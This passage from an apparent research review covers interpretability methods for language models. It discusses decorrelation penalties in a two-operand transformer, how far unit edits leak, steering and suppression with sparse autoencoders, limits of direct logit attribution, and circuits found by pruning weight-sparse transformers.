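Oskin retrained the model with five different weights on the decorrelation penalty and left everything else unchanged. The comparison covers correlation and two properties of the wiring, fan-out and fan-in. Fan-out is the number of later units whose read rows line up with a given concept. Fan-in is the number of tokens, earlier concepts or attention signals needed to reconstruct what a unit responds to.

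| λ for decorrelation | Mean correlation, ignoring sign | Readers per concept (fan-out) | Inputs per unit (fan-in) | Selective feed-forward operands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 20.8 | 2.2 | 78.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 71.2% |
| 0.003 | 0.09 | 7.7 | 1.2 | 70.3% |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 63.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 2.7 | 9.4 | 51.6% |
| 1 | 0.016 | 1.4 | 14.9 | 62.2% |

Without the penalty, a typical concept had about 21 readers and the most widely used had up to 1,200. At the strongest setting, the average was 1.4 and the maximum was 46. Over the same range, the number of inputs per unit rose from 2 to 15. Oskin attributes this rise to the lack of shared concepts, which forces a unit to assemble its input from many separate sources.

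Only the stronger settings reduce the number of readers while increasing the number of inputs. The smallest penalty removed nearly two thirds of the readers and also cut the number of inputs from 2.2 to 1.2. It seems to have eliminated much of the duplication without yet requiring units to recompute anything.

Fan-out comes from comparing weights, while fan-in comes from reconstructing a unit's responses and includes sources that fan-out leaves out, so their averages can move in opposite directions. If both measures counted the same connections, the averages would rise and fall together, since every connection has one sender and one reader. The sweep is therefore good evidence that both properties changed, but it does not show that each lost reader became an extra input elsewhere.

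Decorrelation did not make individual operands more selective. The share of selective operands fell from about 78% to 62%, with a low of 52% at λ = 0.3. Most operand values stayed close to 0 or 1, but more operands fell below the variance threshold. Many operands are just above that threshold, so a small shift in variance can change the share by tens of percentage points between stages of training. For this reason, the table averages three late checkpoints. The dip at λ = 0.3 appeared in all three.

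Oskin did not measure how many concepts each operand represented. In the TinyStories model, decorrelation made neurons more polysemantic by an entropy score, and this sweep doesn't rule out the same effect here. The benefit Oskin claims for decorrelation is easier editing, because a concept with one or two readers has fewer ways to affect the rest of the network.

### The cost in performance

Decorrelation itself had no visible cost in this model. LAMBADA accuracy was 23.2% without it and 23.9% at the strongest setting, and perplexity on ordinary text barely changed. A conventional model that Oskin trained with the same recipe did better on LAMBADA than either:

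| Model | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 25.4% | 109 | 80.7% |
| Learned mix, no decorrelation | 23.2% | 143 | 80.9% |
| Learned mix, λ = 1 for decorrelation | 23.9% | 133 | Not reported |

The difference between the last two rows is too small to count as an improvement. The five successful conventional models in Oskin's follow-up, which differed only in their random starts, scored between 24.8 and 27.4%, a range almost four times as wide as that difference.

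Both versions of the learned mix fall below that whole range, although Oskin describes them as on a par with a conventional model. The gap in LAMBADA perplexity is also large. So performance may well suffer, but any loss comes from the unusual units and the penalties on them, and was there before decorrelation was added.

That cost may be avoidable. In the September follow-up, Oskin trained eight models made entirely of two-operand units, adding a loss that controls how closely each layer's residual stream points toward the final prediction. All eight converged, with perplexities of 19.2 to 19.4 and LAMBADA accuracies of 23.4 to 27.4%, about the same as conventional models. None of them had a decorrelation penalty, so their results don't establish whether the sweep's findings would hold in a stronger model.

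Each row of the sweep is a single training run from one random start, and the failed conventional runs showed that a single run can be misleading. The strong trend in correlation and readers across six settings is unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller differences, such as the dip in selective operands, could be. Oskin expects an ordinary transformer to respond to decorrelation in the same way but did not train one to check.

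The model had 125 million parameters and was trained on a single pass through the data, so it may also have had enough spare capacity that the disadvantage of giving up shared concepts didn't show. A unit with 15 inputs takes more information to specify than one with two, and Oskin expects this to matter when parameters are scarcer.

The largest untested risk, which Oskin raises, is that the network may handle unfamiliar combinations of concepts poorly. A shared unit for negation is available to every later unit, so a network might apply it to a phrase that never appeared in training. If each later unit instead detects negation in its own way, fitted to the contexts in which that unit is useful, a new phrase may activate none of these detectors. A model could do well on ordinary web text without being able to recombine concepts in this way.

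## Editing one concept and explaining one prediction in that transformer

A unit's write column determines what the unit adds to the residual stream, so a simple way to edit a unit is to change that column. Oskin adds a multiple of a word's vector to it:

new write column = old write column + β × E(word)

Here E(word) is the model's vector for the word, and β sets the strength of the edit. After the edit, the unit also raises the logit of the chosen word in proportion to its activation. If the unit detects comparatives and the word is "Paris", the model becomes more likely to predict "Paris" after "bigger". The technique resembles ROME, the method for changing facts mentioned earlier. Oskin wanted to know whether this kind of edit works better on the units of the two-operand transformer than on ordinary units.

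### How far an edit leaks

The same β has very different effects in different units, because a two-operand output never exceeds 1 while an ordinary activation has no upper limit. Oskin therefore scaled β so that every edit would have a strength of 2 nats where its unit was active, which makes a rare word roughly seven times as likely. The off-target effect is again the KL divergence at positions where the unit is inactive.

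An inactive unit can still leak, because its activation is rarely exactly zero. Suppose two units both have an activation of 0.8 on their target, but elsewhere one drops to 0.01 and the other only to 0.1. An edit that raises the word's logit by 2 on the target raises it elsewhere by 0.025 for the first unit and 0.25 for the second. For small changes, the divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½ p(1 − p) δ²

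where p is the word's probability and δ is the change in its logit. The second unit changes the logit ten times as much, so its off-target divergence is about a hundred times as large. Ratios between divergences are therefore much bigger than the differences in logits behind them.

Oskin edited 294 units in the model trained without decorrelation. A unit's crispness is the share of positions at which its value lies within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Edits to crisper units leaked less (rank correlation −0.56). The median off-target divergence was 0.000045 for units that were crisp at 90% of positions or more, and 0.017, about 370 times as much, for units that were crisp at less than half. Edits to units that were active at more positions also tended to leak more (0.43).

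Part of the first correlation is built into the measures, since a unit that stays very close to zero when it is off counts as crisp and has little to leak. Depth may also contribute, because the leakiest units were a small group, mostly in the first layer, where an edit can affect all the later layers. Oskin does not report the correlation within single layers.

The comparison with an ordinary GELU transformer also depends heavily on depth:

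| Layers, numbered 0 to 11 | Off-target divergence of ordinary units relative to two-operand units |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1.4 times |
| 3 to 5 | 2.9 times |
| 6 to 8 | 184 times |
| 9 to 11 | 52 times |

In the later layers, a two-operand unit leaked less than an ordinary one in at least 98% of comparisons. In the early layers, the two-operand outputs were rarely active, and layers 1, 2 and 4 had no two-operand unit that Oskin could edit.

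By the approximation above, a ratio of 184 corresponds to a change in the logit about 14 times as large. The activation functions may explain much of this difference. When an ordinary unit's weighted sum is negative, GELU returns a value between 0 and −0.17, so the edited unit slightly lowers the chosen word's logit where it should be off. In a two-operand unit, two operands of 0.05 give an "A and B" output of only 0.0025. A transformer with ReLU units would have been a useful comparison, because an inactive ReLU unit outputs exactly zero and so has no direct effect on the logit. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from training for crispness.

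Averaged over all positions, including those where the unit is active, the two kinds of edit changed the predictions by similar amounts, with a divergence of 0.019 for two-operand units and 0.026 for ordinary ones. The effects of the two-operand edit are better confined to positions where the unit is active, but those positions may not all involve the intended concept.

### A detector for "king" together with "France"

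A second kind of edit changes what a unit detects. Oskin replaced the two read rows of one unit in layer 6, so that one operand detected "king" and the other "France". Each new row was the average of the vectors entering the layer in contexts that contained the word, minus the average in contexts that did not.

The unit's existing "A and B" output then detected the combination. On new text, its peak value was 0.35 when both words were present and zero when one or both were missing. The peak is well below 1 because the output is a product, and two operands of 0.6 give only 0.36. Oskin says the values are low because a single position in the text rarely carries both concepts strongly. Overwriting the unit probably does the model little harm, since removing any one "A and B" output barely changed the loss.

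Oskin says that an ordinary unit cannot represent such a combination because it has only one weighted sum. This is too strong. If the signals k and f for "king" and "France" are each 0 or 1, a single ReLU unit with a negative bias can compute

ReLU(k + f − 1)

which is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. But if the signal for "king" can reach 2, this unit also responds with 1 to "king" alone. Two-operand units avoid that error, because each operand stops at 1 and a missing concept brings the product close to zero. They also keep the two conditions in separate read rows, which makes it easier to replace one of them.

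The experiment measured only the activation of the new detector. To change the model's behaviour, an editor must also choose which vector the unit adds, and the word's own vector may be a poor choice. Oskin compared two ways of making the model continue a text as if it had already mentioned France. Adding the word's vector late in the network mostly made the model predict "France" itself. Adding a difference of averages at a middle layer also promoted related words such as "Paris" and "French". Without an edit, the KL divergence from the model's predictions after a real mention of France was 0.77. The difference of averages reduced it to 0.45, while the word's vector raised it to between 13 and 30. For "ocean", the difference of averages reduced the divergence from 0.60 to 0.31. Oskin used the word's vector to test how far edits leak, so the figures in the table above may not hold for edits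 that use a difference of averages.

### Editing after decorrelation

Without the decorrelation penalty, many units carry nearly the same concept and many later units read it. Oskin gives the example of a concept active on "data", "school", "work", "research" and "law", which had 691 such readers, most of them near-duplicates of one another. To change such a concept everywhere, an editor has to change all of its copies, a median of 562 units. In the model trained with the strongest decorrelation penalty, Oskin could edit a concept by changing a single unit.

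The off-target effect of the edit also fell. For the groups, it grew from 0.002 to 0.014 as the edits became stronger. For the single units in the decorrelated model, it stayed near 0.0001 at every strength. But this compares a group in one model with a unit in the other, and single units give a different picture:

| What Oskin edited | Off-target divergence before decorrelation | After decorrelation |
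|---|---|---|
| A whole concept | 0.002 to 0.014 (median of 562 units) | About 0.0001 (one unit) |
| A typical crisp unit | 0.000045 | About 0.0005 |
| The leakiest units | Up to about 0.1 | About 0.003 |

A typical crisp unit leaked about ten times as much after decorrelation as before. The penalty mainly removed the worst places to edit. In the decorrelated model, 95% of the editable units were crisp at more than 90% of positions, and almost all of them were in the later layers. A randomly chosen unit is therefore safer to edit in the decorrelated model, but an editor who can measure leakage in advance could find better units in the original.

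Which comparison matters depends on the purpose of the edit. Changing one good copy of a concept may be enough to make the model predict a new word whenever the concept is present, without changing the other 561. Removing the concept is harder, because any remaining copy can still supply it to later layers. Decorrelation should help most with removal, but Oskin's comparison measured only word promotion.

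It is also unclear why the groups leaked so much. If each of 562 units receives 1/562 of the edit, the logit at an off-target position changes by the average of the changes each unit would cause if it received the whole edit alone. Under the quadratic approximation, the group's divergence then cannot exceed the average divergence of its members. The groups may therefore have leaked because they included diffuse units. If so, editing only their crispest members would have been a fairer comparison.

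Having one unit per concept does not necessarily make the concept more compact. Oskin describes decorrelation as spreading each concept wider, which fits the rise in the number of inputs per unit. An editor can change what the concept does by editing one unit, but may have to adjust many inputs to change how the network recognises it. Matching a concept across two separately trained models is also uncertain.

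### Whether a clear meaning makes a better place to edit

In the model without decorrelation, Oskin found that units that promoted a nameable category of words tended to leak more when edited, with a rank correlation of 0.48. Depth may again explain this, because few units in the last layer have a nameable output, and no later layer can spread the effects of an edit made there.

There is also a simpler reason not to expect nameability to help. Oskin judged nameability by the words a unit promotes, but the edit adds a new word to the write column. How far the edit leaks depends mainly on when the unit is active, and we can infer little about that from its old output. The old output matters a great deal in other kinds of edit.

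Most of the evidence on this question comes from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder encodes a trained model's activations x as a longer list of mostly zero features, h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), and reconstructs them as W_D h + b_D. Training minimises the reconstruction error and keeps h sparse with either an L1 penalty or a rule such as top-k. Each feature has a direction, its column of W_D, that researchers can add to the model's activations to steer its output.

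Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 of these autoencoders on three language models. They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who suppressed monosemantic neurons. To score interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. To score steering, they had a language model rate whether the steered text contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The two scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298, which means that the more interpretable of two autoencoders also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among autoencoders with about 50 active features per token, and there was no clear correlation among those with more than 500.

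Steering improved a lot when Wang and colleagues selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. In Gemma-2-2B, the average score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on a scale with a maximum of 2. They also report that the link with interpretability vanished after this selection, with a correlation of −0.07. That correlation is between an autoencoder's overall interpretability and its percentage improvement from selecting features. It does not show whether the selected features were interpretable, or whether the interpretable ones among them steered better than the others.

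An accurate description of a feature may still be of little use for steering, because it usually covers only the inputs that activate the feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separated features that match their inputs from features that have a clear effect on the output, and found that few features do both. One feature in an early layer was strongly active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately did nothing, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A feature in a later layer was not active on words for hair, but amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

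Arad and colleagues then discarded features with little effect on the words they were supposed to promote. This raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in a later layer. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold because they compare their results with lower scores published by another group. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that do interpretability research, similarly reports that agents found features that separated texts almost perfectly, but very few of those features steered reliably.

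Steering and Oskin's edit therefore depend on different properties of a unit. Steering adds a feature's direction whether or not the text would have activated the feature, so the direction's effect matters most. In Oskin's edit, the researcher supplies the new output, and the unit determines only where that output appears. Suppressing a concept depends on both properties, because it removes whatever the unit contributes, but only where the unit is active.

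Studies of suppression do find that clearer units help. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, suppressed concepts such as news topics and parts of speech in two language models. Besides setting units to zero, they tried a gentler method:

new activation = (1 − π) × old activation

Here π is the probability that an activation of that size comes from the concept, if all concepts are equally common. An activation of 3 that comes from sports news with probability 0.9 falls to 0.3. An activation of 1 that is equally likely under four topics falls only to 0.75.

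They scored each edit by the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others, and calculated the same difference for the model's confidence. With the gentler method, autoencoder features scored better than the model's own units in 38 of 40 comparisons. On news topics, for example, the difference in accuracy drops rose from 0.35 to 0.60 with one of the larger autoencoders. When they set the units to zero, the features scored better in only 19 of 40 comparisons. A unit can respond to two concepts with clearly different strengths, and setting it to zero removes that distinction.

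Fereidouni and colleagues also measured how well each representation separated the activations of different concepts. This score correlated at 0.77 with how selective the gentler edits were. But the correlation pools autoencoders with the original models, so it may partly reflect other differences between them. In this study, the model's own units were single entries of a layer's hidden-state vector, where researchers expect more mixing than in the feed-forward neurons that Oskin edited.

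In image models, Filus and Pokuciński (2026, *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*) deleted the features that a classifier relied on most for a given class. Autoencoders with more monosemantic features lost more accuracy on that class. When one feature was deleted, monosemanticity and accuracy loss had a correlation between 0.72 and 0.88, depending on the model and the measure of monosemanticity. This shows that the information was concentrated in a few features. It doesn't show whether the edit left other classes intact, because they measured accuracy only on the target class, and an edit that ruined every class would have scored just as well. Sparsity also varied among the autoencoders, and a sparser one has fewer active features to spread a class over.

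Flovik (2025) did check the other classes when testing *SALVE*, which uses a feature's direction to permanently rescale the final weights of an image classifier. Suppressing a "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero and barely affected the other nine classes. ROME and ordinary steering did about as well, so the result does not show that SALVE's edits are more precise. The name "tower" plausibly described what another feature's images had in common, but not which classes depended on the feature. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, left churches nearly unchanged and slightly improved accuracy on chain saws.

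Some side effects may be easier to predict from a feature's relations to other features than from its meaning. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested this on 300 features in each of four language models. The predictors included how much other directions crowded the feature's direction, how often other features were active at the same time, and how many words the feature directly promoted. Together they predicted side effects better than the frequency or strength of the feature's activation did. Simultaneous activity is close to what a decorrelation penalty reduces, but it was not the leading predictor in any model. Crowding was the best predictor in GPT-2 small, and the direct effect on words was the best predictor of disturbance to other features in Pythia.

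A successful edit is weak evidence that the model uses the edited feature. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) re-examines published features that make a model say it does not know an answer. The published edits added a vector about twice as long as the residual stream, which pushed the activations far outside their normal range. Swapping in values that the features took on natural text changed much less of the behaviour. The same doubt applies to Oskin's edits, since inserting "Paris" at a unit can work whatever the unit's role was before.

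### Why the model predicts "than"

Oskin also used the decorrelated model to explain single predictions. After "The cat is much bigger", it predicts "than", and direct logit attribution gives these as the largest contributions to the logit:

| Component | What it responds to | Contribution to "than" |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward unit | "longer", "more" | +2.9 |
| Attention head | The word "bigger" in the prompt | +2.9 |
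| Feed-forward unit | "more", "less", "weaker" | +1.9 |

The same three components had the largest roles in every other comparative prompt that Oskin tried, such as "the results were more significant". The attention head attended to whichever comparative word the prompt contained. A person can therefore explain the prediction in one sentence: the model predicts "than" because two units have detected a comparative and a head has attended to the word itself.

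To compare models, Oskin counted the effective number of contributors. Such a count gives small contributions less weight, so that ten equal ones count as ten, while one large and nine tiny ones count as little more than one. For "than", the results were:

| Model | Effective contributors |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GELU transformer | About 1,200 |
| Two-operand transformer without decorrelation | About 31 |
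| Two-operand transformer with decorrelation | About 15 |

Changing the units and penalizing them shortened the explanation almost fortyfold, and decorrelation then halved it. Decorrelation also changed which components the explanation included. Without decorrelation, one attention head that attended to "bigger" contributed +3.0, and none of the largest contributors was a feed-forward unit for comparatives.

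The long explanation differs from the short ones because the ordinary transformer had too many contributors to list. Oskin could label neurons there too by the words that activated them, and some clearly responded to comparatives. The numbers call for some caution because Oskin gives no formula for the effective count, and the choice of convention changed explanation lengths enormously in the example at the start. The halving from 31 to 15 also comes from only one prediction and one training run per model.

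Many other predictions had no short explanation even after decorrelation. After "They will never", the contributions to a continuation such as "be" were spread over hundreds of components. Explanations were generally short when feed-forward units were responsible for a confident prediction, as with "than", and long when attention contributed most or when the prediction was a common function word or a punctuation mark.

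### What the contributions leave out

Direct logit attribution lists the components that wrote toward "than" but does not explain why they were active. Explaining that takes another step back through the network, and decorrelation makes this step longer. With the average numbers of inputs given earlier, 31 contributors with about 2.2 inputs each would have 68 inputs, while the 15 contributors after decorrelation, with about 14.9 each, would have 224. This calculation is rough because some contributors are attention heads and the averages cover all units. But it suggests that an explanation two steps deep could be more than three times as long after decorrelation, although the first step is half as long.

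A component can also contribute a lot to the predicted word's logit without making that word more likely. A component that adds 2.9 to the logit of every word leaves all the probabilities unchanged, yet it would appear near the top of a list of contributions to the logit of "than". One remedy is to measure how much each component contributes to the difference between two words' logits, such as those of "than" and the second most likely word.

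The model also normalises its final vector before computing the logits, so the size of one contribution depends on everything else in the vector. This may not matter much in practice. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), which studied how GPT-2 compares years, checked such direct readings against experiments that changed only a component's direct path to the output. The two methods gave the same pattern but different magnitudes.

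Erasure is a more serious problem. A later component can remove what an earlier one has written, and direct logit attribution then assigns large contributions to both, although they mostly cancel. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found that six attention heads in the third layer of a four-layer transformer together removed about 91% of what one head in the first layer had written.

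Janiak and colleagues then looked for prompts on which that first head would seem important. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the attribution credits the head with favouring "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, the head received the same credit, so it could not have been using anything in the cupboard sentence. Four other heads with large contributions lost most of their credit in the same test.

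They recommend checking attributions with activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another text and reruns the rest of the network. This captures both the component's direct effect and its effect through later layers. To check the attributions for "than", one could replace the output of the head that reads "bigger" with its output on "The cat is much loved" and see whether the model still predicts "than".

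## Transformers with most of their weights set to zero

In Oskin's transformer, decorrelation shortened the list of units behind a prediction but left each unit with about 15 inputs. Setting most weights to zero directly limits the number of inputs to each unit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They then searched these models for circuits, the small sets of units and connections that carry out particular behaviours.

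### Training with few connections

The models follow the GPT-2 design, usually with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, called channels. They learned to predict Python code written by GPT-4 models. As in the method from the first section, training keeps only the largest weights after each step and sets the rest to zero, but here each matrix has its own limit on how many it keeps. Suppose the limit is two, and a step changes four weights from 0.9, 0, −0.4 and 0 to 0.88, 0.02, −0.39 and 0.45. Training keeps 0.88 and 0.45, so the fourth connection returns and the third disappears. Training starts with every connection in place and lowers the limit gradually, usually over the first half of the run.

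A top-k rule also keeps only the largest quarter of activations by absolute value at several points in each layer. Gao and colleagues found that this helped, but that much stronger activation sparsity worsened the trade-off between performance and circuit size. They also gave the model a dense table that adjusts the logits based only on the latest token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow each other.

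The limit discourages spreading a concept across many channels. A neuron needs twenty connections to read all of a concept that occupies twenty channels, but only one if the concept occupies a single channel. The limit doesn't directly stop two unrelated concepts from sharing a channel, though, so researchers have to check separately whether each unit has a single meaning.

### How pruning finds a circuit

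Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because the code that follows depends on the type. In a third, it has to choose between one closing bracket and two at the end of a list.

For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. The nodes of a circuit are neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Its edges are the nonzero weights between them. Each node has a mask parameter τ. When τ is positive, the node works normally, and otherwise its activation stays fixed at its average over the training text. Training adjusts only the masks, to minimise

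task loss + λ × number of nodes kept

A mask is either on or off, so a small change to τ usually has no effect, and the gradient that training needs to adjust τ is zero. Gao and colleagues therefore calculated the gradient as if the mask were a smooth S-shaped function. They then chose the number of nodes at which the task loss reached 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

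### The circuit that closes a quotation mark

The clearest circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. To follow it, one needs to know how an attention head chooses where to look. Each position in the text has a query and a key, and a position attends most to the earlier positions whose keys have the largest dot products with its query. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the steps:

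1. The opening token writes to one residual channel if it has a single quotation mark and to another if it has a double one.
2. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer convert these into two new channels. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A head in a later layer uses the first of these new channels as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, it therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type.
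4. A positive value raises the logit of the double closing mark, and a negative value raises that of the single one.

The four main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They also checked the nodes on the whole range of training text and found that only some responded to exactly one thing.

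The explanation of the circuit assumes that the query at the end of the string is constant. Gao and colleagues tested this on ordinary code. Fixing the query at a constant value raised the loss by 0.000026, while removing it raised the loss by 0.000147. A constant therefore preserves about four fifths of the query's contribution, and the rest depends on the text in ways the explanation omits.

### A failure predicted from a circuit

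The bracket task led to a stronger test. Its circuit first detects opening brackets. A head then averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and the circuit uses the average as a measure of how deeply the list is nested. If the average exceeds a threshold, a second head makes the model output two closing brackets.

An average is a poor way to count, because it falls as the text gets longer. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has 0.2, so the threshold separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average is 0.05, and the circuit classifies it as flat. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and cause a flat list to be classified as nested.

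Both errors occurred. On long nested lists, even the complete model stopped predicting the second bracket, and its mistakes followed the activation of the channel that carries the average. A comment with extra brackets also caused an error. These errors are much better evidence for the explanation than low loss on the original task, because the explanation predicted how the complete model would behave on inputs not used for pruning. Ordinary transformers of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use a similar average, but their failure could have another cause.

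This circuit was harder to isolate than the one for quotation marks. Gao and colleagues simplified it by hand, removing a redundant layer and rescaling two nodes to compensate. The six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. They only partly explain the circuit for the task with sets and strings. In their account, one head attaches the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place. They chose all three circuits because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

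### Smaller circuits and their cost

Across the 20 tasks, circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits from an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. Setting every node outside a circuit to its average value preserved performance on the task, while deleting only the circuit's nodes severely damaged it, so by these tests the circuits were both sufficient and necessary.

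Part of the difference in size may arise because size is measured in edges. Ten nodes that feed ten others have 100 edges if every weight is nonzero, but 10 if only a tenth of the weights are nonzero. A sparse model's circuits could therefore have fewer edges without having fewer nodes.

At a fixed number of total weights, greater sparsity made circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better. A wider model has more possible places for its connections, and each neuron has fewer of them. Longer training lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

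Circuit size is also only one measure of how easy a network is to understand. Gao and colleagues tried replacing every activation in a circuit with one of two values, so that each node was either on or off. This tended to work better in models with more nonzero weights, the opposite of the trend for circuit size. Some nodes had interpretable intermediate values. For example, one node had different levels for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. To explain such a node fully, one has to describe how strongly it is active as well as when.

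*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) obtained small circuits from sparse activations rather than sparse weights. The median circuit had 12 neurons, but this counts only feed-forward neurons, and each circuit was found for a single prompt.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Zeros save little work on current hardware. An AI graphics chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second when multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on the circuits that can handle scattered ones. Training also calculates a possible change for every weight, including the zeros, to decide which connections to keep. Leo Gao, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls this inefficiency "a terrible cost" for being certain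 that the interactions between units are sparse.

Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in November 2026. In a comment on Leo Gao's forum announcement of the paper, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the circuits behind a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons. Gao and colleagues expect that circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large even if the method worked, and that people might need automated tools to read them.

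### Bridges to an ordinary model

One way to avoid this problem is to use a small sparse model to explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues took an ordinary model that was already trained, trained a sparse model alongside it, and connected the two with bridges, one before each attention or feed-forward step. A bridge has an encoder f, which converts the ordinary model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder g, which converts it back.

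The training loss has three terms besides the usual one for predicting text. The first measures how well each bridge translates the activations in both directions. The other two penalize the KL divergence between the ordinary model's predictions and those of hybrid models. One kind of hybrid runs the ordinary model up to some layer, applies f, and finishes in the sparse model. The other starts in the sparse model, applies g, and finishes in the ordinary one. With L layers there are about 2ᴸ ways to mix the two models, so training covers only the hybrids that switch once.

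The bridges make it possible to choose an edit in the sparse model and apply it to the ordinary one. If a channel has the value c on the actual prompt and c′ on a contrasting prompt, the change to the ordinary model's activations is

s × (c′ − c) × d

where d is the direction that the bridge assigns to that channel and s runs from 0 to 1. In a pair of four-layer models, Gao and colleagues took the channel for the type of quotation mark and changed it from "double" to "single". The ordinary model's probability of a single closing mark rose steeply. They also edited a channel that distinguishes lines beginning with words such as "while", which end in a colon, from other lines. After "return True", the edit made the ordinary model more likely to predict a colon, but the effect was weaker.

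So a change to one concept can carry over from the sparse model to the ordinary one, at least in two hand-picked cases. Because s never exceeds 1, the edit does not push the sparse channel past a value it takes on real code, unlike the very large edits in the previous section. But the results cover only the tokens the edits were meant to affect, so they do not show whether other predictions stayed the same. They also do not show whether the ordinary model uses a circuit like the sparse one, because the bridges were trained to make hybrids of the two models work, and a direction that changes the answer may be only one of several that the ordinary model uses.

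### Circuits that the full model does not use

The 16-fold difference and most of the explanations depend on pruning. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories, and tested whether the pruned circuits describe what the full models do. The three tasks were:

- predicting "he" or "she" after a sentence such as "when leo ran to the beach"
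- predicting "him" or "her" in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him"
- deciding whether a sentence ends with a question mark or a full stop

On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model at the same task loss. On the question task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori measured circuit size by counting nodes, so the advantage on the pronoun tasks can't come merely from fewer edges between the same number of nodes.

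Drori then changed the first task into a nonsense one, where the model had to predict "when" after a sentence about a woman and "is" after one about a man. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar loss on the real task. The full model had never learned the nonsense rule, so finding a small circuit with low loss does not show that the model contains the behaviour.

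Deleting nodes can create a behaviour by removing the nodes that cancelled it. Suppose that after women's names one node adds 4 to the logit of "when" and another subtracts 4. The two cancel in the full model, but a circuit that keeps only the first will predict "when". Pruning has many chances to produce such a circuit, since even 5,000 nodes contain about 10⁷⁸ different sets of 30.

In the circuits for the real tasks, several components behaved differently from how they did in the full model:

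| Component | In the pruned circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head, "he" or "she" | Attends equally to every token | Attends strongly to the name |
| Node in the first layer, "him" or "her" | Negative on women's names | Positive on men's names |
| Attention output, "him" or "her" | Final value depends on the gender of the first name | Final value does not depend on the first name |
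| Feed-forward output, question marks | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | Final value does not distinguish questions |

The head in the first row still works in the circuit because the only values left are large on names and close to zero on other tokens, so averaging over all the tokens moves the same information as attending to the name. An explanation based on the circuit would leave out the step in which the full model finds the name.

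Drori also tested the circuits on sentences unlike the ones used for pruning. In the pruning sentences for "him" or "her", the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the pronoun right either by matching the first person's gender, which is the correct rule, or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The rules give different answers for "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", where "him" is correct but the second rule gives "her". The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Yet when Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, many of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss followed the second rule and gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero.

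This result is partly due to the test sentences, which did not favor the correct rule over the wrong one. Including pairs of the same gender would have ruled out the wrong rule. But the person designing a task won't always know which distinctions matter, and the nonsense task shows a problem that better sentences would not obviously solve.

### Is the fault in the pruning or in the training?

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but that the results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. A sparse model may compute simply even if pruning describes its computation badly. This distinction does matter for the 16-fold result, because Gao and colleagues used pruning to measure how simple the computation was. Drori proposes repeating the comparison with a more faithful method.

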